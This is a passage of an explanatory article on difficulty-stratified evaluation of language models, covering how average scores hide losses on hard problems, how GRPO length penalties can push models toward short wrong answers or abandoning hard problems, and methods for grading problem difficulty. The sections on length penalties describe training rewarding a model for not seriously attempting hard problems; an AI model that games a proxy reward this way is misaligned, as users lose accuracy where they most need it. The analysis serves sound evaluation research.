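# Measuring accuracy by problem difficulty to catch losses on hard problems that an average hides

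## How an average score can hide the loss of hard problems

Difficulty-stratified evaluation means scoring a language model separately on easy and hard test problems, in addition to computing the single average that developers usually report. Developers use it mainly to check whether a change, such as retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), has improved the model. The average can rise even though the changed model solves fewer hard problems, because gains on many easy problems can outweigh losses on a few hard ones. A developer who looks only at the average may then release a model that has become worse at the work for which people most need a strong model.

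### Benchmarks, sampled answers and pass rates

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with some way of checking the answers. HumanEval, an early programming benchmark, has 164 small Python tasks, and an answer counts as correct if the code passes the task's unit tests. A language model usually picks each token of its answer (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore sample several answers to each problem. The *pass rate* of a problem is the share of those answers that are correct.

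Pass rates vary widely within one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, reports results for three example tasks. The paper's Codex model had a 0.9 chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list, a 0.17 chance for a function to sum the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.005 chance for a function to unscramble a string.

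*Pass@1* is the mean pass rate over all problems, or the expected share of problems that the model solves with one sampled answer each. Codex scored 28.8%. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k answers is correct, and with 100 answers per problem Codex reached 70.2%. To estimate pass@k, the Codex researchers sampled n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. At k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the problem's pass rate.

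Pass@1 is usually the best figure for comparing an old model with a new one, because most users get one answer, not the best of many. Pass@k with a large k can also make a loss look smaller. Suppose every hard problem has a pass rate of 40% under the old model and 28% under the new one. Pass@8 then falls from about 98% to about 93%, so a 12-point drop in pass@1 appears as a drop of only about 5 points in pass@8.

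### Why developers want shorter reasoning

Since OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, many language models have written out long working, made up of *reasoning tokens*, before they answer. Willison pointed out in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that OpenAI bills these tokens as output even though its API does not show them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users also have to wait while the model generates them.

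Long reasoning seems to help where problems are difficult. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers, with no constraint on how it reached them. Its pass@1 on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew steadily longer over the same period. (The two rose together, which is weaker than showing that length caused the gain.)

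Much of the reasoning is nonetheless wasted. Guo and colleagues report that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones but still reasons excessively on simpler questions. *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that R1 answered every question in a set of extremely simple ones correctly, but used about 622 tokens per answer. The models that reason at greatest length are also not the most accurate. In *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese logic problems, median reasoning length ranged from 15,200 tokens per problem for one model to 52,700 for GLM-5.3. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had medians of 22,300 and 16,100. In the runs it completed, GLM-5.3 generated an estimated 6,800 tokens on average after drafting a full answer.

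So developers have good reason to train for brevity, and *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes recent work that treats efficient reasoning as a goal in its own right. One common method is a length penalty, which lowers the training reward as the answer gets longer. The resulting preference for short answers is stored in the model's parameters, as *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) notes, so users can't adjust it like a setting, and changing it requires expensive retraining.

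Brevity is a *proxy*, something measurable that a developer optimises in place of the real goal, which here is an answer without wasted work. An average benchmark score is a proxy too. The same cut in tokens may remove waste from an easy problem and necessary steps from a hard one. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models already tend to reason too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones, which adds to the concern.

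### The weighted sum

To see such a loss, an evaluator sorts the test problems into groups of similar difficulty, called *strata*, and scores each stratum separately. A *hard-problem loss* is a drop in accuracy on the hard stratum from the old model to the new one.

The benchmark score is the mean pass rate over all problems. Grouping the problems does not alter that mean, so the score also equals the sum, over strata, of each stratum's share of the problems times its own score. Write this down for both models, subtract, and the shares factor out:

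change in the average = sum over strata of (share of problems × change in that stratum)

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) state the same identity in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, with difficulty as a continuous scale. The average change therefore depends on how the two models differ at each level of difficulty and on how many problems of each level the benchmark happens to include.

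In a hypothetical benchmark of 500 problems, 400 are easy and 100 are hard. The old model solves 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, while the new model solves 94% and 28%. The new model therefore solves 16 more easy problems and 12 fewer hard ones, a net gain of four. Its average score rises from 80.0% to 80.8%, even though the number of hard problems solved falls by 30%.

Nothing about either model needs to change for the verdict to flip. If the benchmark had contained a different share of hard problems, the same four accuracies would have given these averages:

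| Share of hard problems | Old model | New model | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0% | 87.4% | +2.4 |
| 20% | 80.0% | 80.8% | +0.8 |
| 25% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 65.0% | 61.0% | −4.0 |

The break-even share of hard problems is the easy gain divided by the sum of the easy gain and the hard loss, here 4/(4 + 12) = 25%. The average rises if hard problems make up less than this share of the set and falls if they make up more. When hard problems make up 20% of the set, a one-point gain on the easy stratum offsets a four-point loss on the hard one. When they make up 10%, it offsets a nine-point loss. On the 500-problem benchmark, a model that solved every easy problem and no hard ones would score 80.0%, the same as the old model.

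The example ignores the random error that real accuracy measurements always have. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that with 16 or fewer sampled answers per problem, separate runs of the same model differed by more than 3 points. A 0.8-point rise could easily be chance, and a 12-point fall on 100 problems also needs a statistical test.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided competition mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on one level only. The average accuracy of the copy trained on level 3 rose from 70.2% to 71.9% across the five levels, but its accuracy on level 5, the hardest, fell from 43.5% to 40.0%. The changes on levels 1 to 5 were +0.5, +2.5, +5.5, +3.5 and −3.5 points. Each level counts for a fifth of the average, so the gains on the first four levels outweighed the loss on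 level 5 and the average rose by 1.7 points.

This is thin evidence of a lasting loss on hard problems. The largest gain came on problems that the model had trained on, and the level scores have no error margins. On a separate test set, a level-3 model scored 45.0% on level 5 against 22.5% for the original, although the researchers had picked that version of the model for its score on the same test set. The experiment does clearly show that similar averages can hide differences on hard problems. All five copies averaged between 71.5% and 72.5%, while their level-5 scores ranged from 40.0% to 46.5%.

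The mix of difficulties in a test can also decide which of two unrelated models has the higher average. *LED-BENCH* (2026), which tests how well models read large engineering drawings, scores medium and hard questions separately. Qwen3.8-Max is ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna on the medium questions, 49.97% to 48.59%, but behind on the hard ones, 42.09% to 44.60%. An average weighted by the number of questions at each level would put Luna ahead once hard questions make up more than about 35% of the total.

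### Why this is cancellation and not Simpson's paradox

This effect is different from Simpson's paradox, although people often call it that. In Simpson's paradox, the overall comparison reverses in every subgroup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* gives the standard medical example, in which treated patients recover more often than untreated patients overall, but less often among men and less often among women. This can happen only if the proportion of men differs between the treated and untreated groups.

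When two models are tested on the same set of problems, the average must fall if accuracy falls in every stratum. Each stratum has the same share for both models, so the change in the average is a sum of negative terms. In the 500-problem example, accuracy rises in one stratum and falls in the other, and the two changes partly cancel. The average correctly reflects the four additional problems the new model solves, but it contains no information about which problems those are.

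Simpson's paradox becomes possible when the two models are tested on different mixes of easy and hard problems. Suppose the new model is better on both, scoring 94% on easy problems and 44% on hard ones, but is tested on a set that is half hard. Its average is 69%, against the old model's 80% on the original set, so it looks 11 points worse. This can happen when someone compares usage logs from before and after a release and users have started asking harder questions in the meantime. It can also happen by accident on a fixed benchmark. If the evaluator drops unfinished answers instead of marking them wrong, and one model runs out of tokens on hard problems more often than the other, hard problems count for less in that model's average. Running both models on the same problems and counting every answer prevents this. Gains on easy problems can still cancel losses on hard ones, and only separate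 scores for each stratum will show that.

### When the average is the right summary

An average over all problems is the right basis for a decision when the mix of problems in the test matches the mix in actual use and a wrong answer does equal harm on easy and hard problems. In the example, if one user request in five is as hard as the problems in the hard stratum and wrong answers do equal harm, the new model is a small improvement and the developer should prefer it. Sun and colleagues make the related point that an uneven spread of difficulty is not a flaw in a benchmark if it fits the purpose of the evaluation.

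The first condition often fails because benchmark makers rarely choose problems to match anyone's workload. If half of a company's requests are hard, the bottom row of the table applies, and the new model is 4 points worse for that company, whatever the published average.

If errors do more harm in some strata than in others, each stratum's term in the sum also needs a weight for the harm an error does there. With 20% hard problems, the gain on easy problems contributes 3.2 and the loss on hard problems 2.4, so the new model stops being an improvement once an error on a hard problem is a third more harmful than one on an easy problem. If it is three times as harmful, the balance is 3.2 − 7.2, a net loss of 4.0. Errors on hard problems often do more harm, because a user who brings a hard problem is less likely to notice a wrong answer. But a wrong proof does no harm if an automatic checker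 rejects it, while a wrong answer to a simple question about a drug dose may go straight into use. The weights therefore have to be set according to the application.

For some purposes, no weighting of the whole set is adequate. Someone who wants to know whether a model can still handle the hardest problems learns little from its score on the rest, and when scores are close to the maximum, the easy problems no longer separate good models. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over legal and other rules, includes a separate hard set partly on the grounds that aggregate scores over thousands of problems can obscure meaningful differences.

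A stratum score is itself an average, and losses can cancel inside it in the same way, so the strata must be narrow enough to keep unlike problems apart and large enough to measure. A stratified comparison then goes as follows:

1. Sort the problems into strata, and decide how large a loss would matter, before seeing the new model's results.
2. Run the old and the new model on the same problems under the same settings, with several sampled answers to each, and count unfinished answers as wrong.
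3. Compute each problem's pass rate, then each stratum's mean, for both models.
4. Report the change in every stratum with its number of problems and its margin of error, next to the change in the average.
5. Check that the weighted sum of the stratum changes gives back the change in the average.
6. Recompute the sum with the shares and error costs of the intended use, and decide on that figure together with the hard stratum's own.

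## Why training for brevity or a proxy can cost hard problems

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Adding a length penalty to the score affects easy and hard problems differently, because nearly every attempt at an easy problem succeeds, short or long, while correct attempts at a hard problem are rare and tend to be long.

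### One training step

A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step goes as follows:

1. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's *advantage*.
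4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Step 3 compares an answer only with other answers to the same problem. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no influence on that step.

A length penalty changes this. In a simple version the reward is

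r = y − αL/Lmax

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length in tokens, Lmax is the greatest length allowed, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

### Three groups of eight answers

Suppose all eight answers to an easy problem are correct, with lengths of 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% of Lmax. Their rewards now differ only through length. The shortest answer has an advantage of +1.53 and the longest −1.53, so training favours brevity. These figures do not depend on α. Halving α halves the differences between rewards, but it also halves the standard deviation, and the two cancel. A developer who chooses a very small α to be safe therefore gets the same push towards brevity on this problem as one who chooses a large α. (The cancellation fails only when α is so small that the constant which implementations add to avoid dividing by zero takes over.)

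Now suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, with the same eight lengths. The advantages are also the same, so the shortest wrong answer gets +1.53. This group would have had no effect on training without the length penalty, but with the penalty it only trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

In a third group, one answer is correct at the full length Lmax and seven are wrong at a quarter of it. The correct answer earns 1 − α and each wrong one earns −α/4, so the correct answer earns more only if α < 4/3. Its advantage is +2.65 below that threshold and −2.65 above it, so a penalty above 4/3 makes training suppress the only correct answer in the group.

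An α of 4/3 is very strong, since the penalty on a full-length answer then exceeds the reward for being correct. At lower values, the harm comes mainly from groups with no correct answer, which are more common when the pass rate is low. All eight answers are wrong in 17% of groups at a pass rate of 20%, and in 66% at a pass rate of 5%. On the problem with the 5% pass rate, about two-thirds of groups therefore push the model towards shorter wrong answers, and only the rest contain a correct answer to reinforce. The large advantage of a rare correct answer may still outweigh this effect. But if answers do get shorter, the model will find solutions that need many steps less often, and groups with no correct answer will become more common.

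Training for brevity on some problems also shortens answers to others, because the same parameters produce every answer. In *PACE*, Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for brevity on mathematics alone, and its answers to programming problems became 31% shorter. Accuracy on those problems rose slightly, from 35.0% to 36.8%, so this effect is not always harmful. Still, a developer can't confine the effect of a length penalty to the problems in the training set.

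### How strong a penalty a problem can bear

Feng and colleagues derive a limit on α from the *required reasoning length* of a problem, the least reasoning with which the model can solve it reliably. Call this length L*. A correct answer of that length earns 1 − αL*/Lmax. A model that gives up at once produces a wrong answer of almost no length, which earns about 0. Training favours the correct answer only if

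α < Lmax/L*

For a correct answer to score more than giving up, the penalty per token must stay below 1/L*, where L* is the number of tokens the problem needs. That limit is 1/500 for a problem that needs 500 tokens and 1/12,000 for one that needs 12,000. With a fixed penalty of 1/5,000 per token, a correct answer scores 0.9 on the first problem but −1.4 on the second, which is worse than giving up.

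They conclude that any fixed penalty is either too strong for hard problems or too weak to shorten easy ones. The claim about easy problems is doubtful under GRPO, because α cancels in groups where every answer is correct. The claim about hard problems is sound, but their stated limit is too loose. A problem that can be solved in a given setting never needs more than Lmax tokens there, so Lmax/L* is never below 1, and any α below 1 would count as safe for every problem.

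The derivation assumes that a long enough attempt always succeeds. Many hard problems are only *partially solvable*, meaning that the model gets them right in some samples and wrong in others. If an attempt of length L* succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p − αL*/Lmax, and the limit tightens to

α < p × Lmax/L*

The following table uses invented problems and an Lmax of 16,000 tokens.

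| Problem | Tokens needed | Chance of success | Limit on α if success were certain | Limit on α at the actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 100% | 32 | 32 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 80% | 4 | 3.2 |
| Hard | 12,000 | 20% | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Very hard | 16,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |

An α of 0.3 is well within the limit for the first two problems but exceeds it for the last two, where the model gets more reward on average by not making a serious attempt. Because of its normalisation, GRPO only approximately maximises expected reward, so the figures in the last column are rough, but their order should hold. As the length penalty increases, the first problems to stop being worth a serious attempt are those that need long reasoning and that the model often gets wrong anyway.

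### Designs meant to spare hard problems

If the length penalty applies only to correct answers, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length. A group with no correct answers then has no effect on training, and training no longer favours shorter wrong answers. The expected reward of a long attempt becomes p(1 − αL*/Lmax), which is positive whenever α < Lmax/L*. This is the looser limit again, and it does not depend on p, the chance of success.

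Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) object in *Think Dense, Not Long* that wrong answers still distort the comparison, because their zero rewards pull down the group's mean. In effect, the algorithm compares a correct answer's length with the average correct length multiplied by the pass rate. If two answers in eight are correct and average 8,000 tokens, the comparison length is 2,000, so a correct answer of 6,000 tokens counts as far too long although it is shorter than the average correct answer. The algebra is right, but the distortion shifts every correct answer equally, so it doesn't change which of them training prefers. It does weaken the reinforcement of all of them, but dividing by the standard deviation reverses much of that.

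To fix this, they compare lengths only among the correct answers and multiply the result by the pass rate. On the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 21.9% to 26.5% with 21% fewer tokens.

Contrary to the usual account, the plain linear penalty used for comparison raised the same model's AIME score from 21.9% to 23.3% and lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 81.2% to 76.1%. On a second model both scores fell, by 3.6 points on AIME and 9.7 on GSM8K. The penalty had shortened GSM8K answers by 75% or more. This would be expected if α cancels on easy problems, because the pressure to shorten answers would then stay at full strength until short answers started to fail. Someone checking a model trained for brevity should therefore look for losses on easy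 problems too.

**Scaling the penalty by the pass rate.** *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the penalty by the pass rate, the share of the group's answers that are correct. (The abstract calls the scaling inverse, but the formula multiplies.) When one answer in eight is correct, the penalty is an eighth of its full strength. The expected reward is then p − αpL*/Lmax, and p drops out here as well. Feng and colleagues use a steeper curve, 1 − cos(πp/2), which leaves about 2% of the penalty at a pass rate of one in eight, 29% at one in two and all of it when every answer is correct.

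The two designs differ when every answer is wrong. The cosine curve sets the penalty to exactly zero, so the group has no effect on training. Xiang and colleagues keep a minimum penalty, as if one answer in the group had been correct. GRPO's standard normalisation scales small reward differences up to about the same size as large ones, so even this small penalty should push the model towards shorter wrong answers almost as strongly as a larger one would.

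With every answer stopped at 4,096 tokens, their trained version of DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 24% on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 together, using an average of 2,254 tokens. The original model scored 22% with an average of 3,906 tokens, which is close to the cap. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, Peng and colleagues measured 31.1% for the original on the 2025 problems, at 8,301 tokens per answer. The first comparison therefore shows that the trained model does better under a tight cap, but not that it kept the accuracy the original has when it is free to reason at length.

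To test what the scaling contributes, Feng and colleagues trained a second model without it. The two models wrote answers of similar length, but the one trained without scaling scored 80.2% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 (500 competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's) and 42.5% instead of 52.7% on AIME 2024. So the loss of accuracy depends on which answers are shortened, not just on how many tokens are removed in total. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of difficulty, because the drop in points was larger on the easier benchmark and the training run without scaling also became numerically unstable, which could account for part of the loss.

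*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) penalises only answers near the length limit. The penalty rises from 0 to 1 across a buffer just before the maximum. It is multiplied by the problem's pass rate for correct answers, while wrong answers receive the full penalty. If a problem has a pass rate of 10% and its solution fills the whole allowance, a correct answer scores 0.9 and a wrong one −1. The average is −0.81, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer that ends before the buffer. This should harm only problems that need nearly all of the 16,000 tokens allowed in training. The 15-billion-parameter model improved on AIME 2025 and three other benchmarks with outputs 30–50% shorter, but the paper does not compare its penalty with other designs at equal training compute.

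The simplest length penalty, truncation, gives zero reward to any answer over a fixed limit and ignores length below it. A short wrong answer therefore earns no more than a long one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that when accuracy falls under this rule, the optimisation is at fault, not the penalty. Early in their training, nearly half of the problems had no rewarded answer among 16, mostly because every answer exceeded the limit. Later, about 40% had 16 correct answers. Neither kind of problem gives a useful comparison between answers, so problems with mixed results drive the training, and early on these tend to be ones the model can already solve briefly.

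With three changes to its training, a 7-billion-parameter model recovered all of its lost accuracy on AIME 2024 while its answers became over 70% shorter. The first change normalised advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group. The second discarded the all-zero and all-correct groups and drew replacements. The third relaxed a rule that had been blocking updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models often use to begin a new line of reasoning.

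This is good evidence that training for brevity need not lower accuracy on hard problems, at least at the level of AIME and for a model whose answers started out much longer than necessary. But if a problem can't be solved within the truncation length, every attempt earns zero, the filter discards the group, and training never reinforces a solution.

### The argument that shorter reasoning is more accurate

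Reasoning tokens could be harmful, not just useful or wasteful, because each further step is another chance to make a mistake. *CRISP*, a paper on teaching a model to imitate its own concise answers, formalizes this argument.

*CRISP* (2026) trains a model to be concise without a length penalty or correct answers. It adds an instruction to be concise to the model's prompt and records the probabilities the model then assigns to each next token. It then trains the same model to match those probabilities without the instruction. Accuracy rose in some cases. Qwen3-14B improved from 93.0% to 96.3% on MATH-500 with 56% fewer tokens, and a smaller Llama-based model improved on all five benchmarks tested, including both years of AIME.

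To explain the gains, the researchers suppose that each token independently has a small probability e of introducing an error that ruins the answer. An answer of L tokens is then correct with probability

(1 − e)^L

Under this model, removing any token raises accuracy, so the gain is largest on the problems that lose the most tokens, which are usually the hard ones. If the model were right, training for brevity would help hard problems most instead of hurting them.

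The researchers' illustrative error rate of one in 10,000 is clearly too high for Qwen3-14B. It implies a score of 66% on MATH-500 before training, but the measured score was 93.0%. A fairer test is to set the error rate e separately for each benchmark so that the formula reproduces the accuracy before training, and then use it to predict the accuracy at the new length.

| Benchmark | Tokens before and after | Accuracy before | Predicted after | Measured after |
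|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,139 → 1,808 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 13,222 → 8,261 | 75.0% | 83.5% | 73.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 15,622 → 10,611 | 69.2% | 77.9% | 62.9% |

The prediction is close on the easiest benchmark, but on the hardest it is 15 points too high and has the wrong sign.

In the researchers' model, removing tokens helps less when errors are correlated than when they are independent. A single error already ruins the answer, so the errors that follow from it do no further damage. If errors come in bursts of ten, the same error rate per token produces a tenth as many bursts, so more answers contain no errors and removing tokens gains less. The researchers nevertheless regard independence as a cautious assumption, because they expect one false step to lead to others and think this would make shortening even more valuable.

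A more serious weakness is that the formula ignores the benefits of reasoning, so it predicts that an answer of zero tokens is certain to be correct. Some tokens carry steps that the solution needs, and others catch earlier mistakes. Suppose instead that accuracy is near zero below the required reasoning length and follows (1 − e)^L above it. Then shortening the reasoning from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 on an easy problem that needs 1,000 raises accuracy a little, but shortening it from 15,000 to 10,000 on a hard problem that needs 12,000 drops accuracy to near zero. This version fits the table, though three benchmarks are too few to confirm it.

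Shortening doesn't explain all the reported gains. After training with an instruction to keep every necessary step on difficult problems, the Llama-based model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 33.3% to 42.1%. Its answers also became 2.5% longer, so the gain can't be due to shorter answers having fewer chances for error.

*CRISP* says its method adapts to difficulty automatically, because even a model told to be concise still reasons at length on hard problems. The method did shorten answers by a smaller proportion on AIME 2025 than on MATH-500, 32% against 56%, but it removed more tokens per answer, about 5,000 against 2,300. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell for both Qwen models under both instructions that the researchers tested on them. With a plain request for concision, it fell by 11.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6.3 for the 14-billion one. With an instruction to keep necessary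 steps on difficult problems, it fell by 4.6 and 2.1. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 6.3 points is about two of them. Still, accuracy fell in all four cases, and for both models it fell less with the milder instruction.

### When the proxy is an average

Training can lower a model's accuracy on hard problems even without a length penalty. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training problems, so gains on easy problems can outweigh losses on hard ones, depending on the mix of problems in the training set.

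That mix may differ from the one the developer planned. Pardinas and colleagues trained on five kinds of task together and found that quick tasks crowded out slow ones. Early in training, function calling made up 20.5% of completed answers instead of the planned 10%, and logic puzzles made up 5.7% instead of the planned 15%. They corrected this by sampling the under-represented tasks more often. They also note that discarding groups of answers that all received the same reward can shift the mix again, because harder tasks produce fewer groups with any successful answers.

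Under GRPO, a length penalty gives more weight to easy problems. A problem that the model always solves normally has no influence on training, but a length penalty makes its advantages almost as large as those of a problem that the model solves half the time. If the model always solves 40% of the problems, as it did late in the training that Liu and colleagues describe, a graded penalty would make that large share of the batch train the model to be brief.

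When no program can check the answers, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Its mistakes might well be concentrated on hard problems, where a confident wrong answer is difficult to recognise. None of the length-training experiments above used a reward model, so they provide no evidence either way.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and usually keep the one with the best validation score, which is another way of optimising an average. Pardinas and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 150 onwards and kept the one from step 250, which had the highest mean accuracy over their five kinds of task. Choosing by mean accuracy would not have prevented a loss on hard problems, though nothing suggests that one occurred.

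The two versions of Qwen3-14B in *CRISP* show how much can depend on the choice of average:

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean over all 560 problems | Mean of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.0% | 75.0% | 69.2% | 90.8% | 79.1% |
| Told to keep necessary steps | 95.2% | 75.0% | 67.1% | 92.6% | 79.1% |
| Told only to be concise | 96.3% | 73.8% | 62.9% | 93.3% | 77.7% |

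The last version has the highest average across all the problems but the lowest score on both sets of hard problems. A developer who pools the problems would keep it, while one who gives each benchmark equal weight would reject it.

The same thing can happen within a single training run. The researchers tracked Qwen3-8B as its answers to MATH-500 shrank to less than half their original length. By the end of the run, accuracy had fallen from about 95% to 93% on MATH-500 and from 70–74% to about 57% on AIME 2024. Pooled accuracy across the two benchmarks' 530 problems would have fallen by less than three points.

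## Grading problems by difficulty

MATH-500 can serve as an easy stratum and AIME as a hard one, but most evaluators have a single benchmark or a mixed set of their own problems. They must grade each problem by difficulty before sorting the set into strata. The grade can come from a judgement about the problem, from measurements of the task, or from the results of models that have attempted it. These grades often disagree, so the choice of method affects which losses the evaluator can see.

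### Labels from the source

Using difficulty grades that the benchmark already includes takes the least work. MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, labels each problem from level 1 to level 5. In *OMNI-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) rated 4,428 olympiad-level problems from 0 to 10, in steps as small as a quarter of a point. They took the ratings from a page on Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a website for competition mathematics. For contests missing from that page, they had GPT-4o assign ratings based on rated examples. As confirmation, they report that the ratings put the contests in much the same order as a tier list they had drawn up earlier. This agreement is weak evidence because they had consulted the same website for the tier list.

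Human labels describe what is hard for people, which may not be hard for models. *RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared AoPS-style ratings of 2,000 problems with the results of 35 language models. The rank correlation between a problem's rating and the share of models that failed it was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Assuming roughly normal distributions, about 40% of the highest-rated quarter of problems would be among the quarter that models fail most often, compared with 25% by chance. The correlation may be higher for problem sets with a wider range of ratings, because these problems all came from a collection of difficult ones.

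Experts don't fully agree on how difficult a question is. *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty* (2025) found only moderate correlations between professors' difficulty estimates for questions on advanced machine learning. The professors rarely predicted that fewer than half of the students would answer a question correctly, which suggests that they overlooked trick questions.

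An evaluator should also check where a benchmark's difficulty labels came from. Easy2Hard-Bench provides standardised difficulty labels for six sets of problems. According to *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), the labels for competition mathematics, programming contests and chess puzzles come from human results, while those for the other three sets come from the results of language models. Pooling the six sets would mix problems that are hard for people with problems that are hard for models.

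### Ratings from a language model

A language model can rate the difficulty of unlabelled problems with one call each, but does so poorly without guidance. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates with the measured difficulty of questions from exams such as the SAT and the US medical licensing exam. The estimates clustered at the easy end of the scale, and larger models were not reliably better. The models also made the same mistakes, agreeing with each other more than with the human results, so averaging their ratings would leave much of the error in place.

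A written rubric helps evaluators grade problems by difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes rubrics that define each level of a demand, such as a kind of knowledge, and give three example problems per level. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with levels that five people had settled on together, with an average agreement of 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as people do, but the evaluator still has to check separately whether models fail the problems with high ratings.

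People should still review some of the ratings. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) proposes identifying the ratings most likely to conflict with human judgement, so that reviewers can focus on them. Its experiments covered the difficulty of English sentences, so the method may not carry over to mathematics or code. The evaluator should also rate each problem once and keep the rating, because rerunning the rater could move problems between strata.

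### Measurable features of the task

Some tasks have countable properties that predict failure. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) studied 45,769 tasks in which a coding agent is given a software repository and a problem description and must write a fix that passes the tests. They computed 54 features of the reference fix, the repository and the description, and used them to train a statistical model to predict whether a particular agent would succeed.

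The predictor had an AUC of 0.863, which means that it ranked a task the agent solved at least once as easier than a task the agent never solved 86% of the time (guessing gives an AUC of 0.5). The three most useful features were the number of lines the reference fix deletes, the number of separate places it edits and the average distance between those places. Using only the wording of the description gave an AUC of 0.599.

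Once the predictor is trained, grading a new task requires no model runs, and the same task always gets the same grade. But the method needs a reference fix for every task, and Al-Haque and Johnson trained on about 36,600 tasks that the agent had already attempted. The features that predict failure for this agent may matter less for an agent that searches a repository differently. Because the researchers split the data by task, the same repository could appear in both the training and test data. Repository features alone gave an AUC of 0.839, and part of that could come from the predictor learning which repositories the agent does badly on.

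For mathematics, useful features are harder to find. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict from the text of two problems which was harder for their 35 models, and it reached an AUC of about 0.72. The amount of reasoning a problem requires is a more promising feature, but it is difficult to measure.

### Pass rates of other models

The most direct way to measure how hard a problem is for models is to run models on it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a set of reference models that answer it wrongly, and stresses that the result depends on the set. If all the reference models are weak, they fail every problem above a modest level of difficulty, and the grade can't separate hard problems from very hard ones. A set of only strong models can't separate easy problems from moderate ones, because the models solve both.

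In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran six models eight times on each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and sorted the problems into four difficulty tiers. The original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved over half of the easy tier but only about 10% of the medium tier. Versions trained on roughly 1,000 long worked solutions solved about 90% of the medium tier and 25% of the hard tier. However, the researchers drew the boundaries by hand after looking at these models' results, which exaggerates the differences in accuracy between tiers.

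### Item response theory

A raw failure rate is misleading when different models have attempted different problems. This often happens when an evaluator combines published results, since a problem that only strong models attempted will look easier than it is. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating the ability of each model together with the difficulty of each problem. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

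P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. A model therefore has a 50% chance on a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. Other combinations give these chances:

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of ability 0 | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| Model of ability 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

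Suppose that only models of ability 2 attempt problem A and 60% of their answers are correct, while only models of ability 0 attempt problem B and 40% of theirs are correct. Going by failure rates, B is harder, at 60% against 40%. To find the difficulties, solve the formula for each problem:

- difficulty of A = 2 − ln(0.6/0.4) = 1.59
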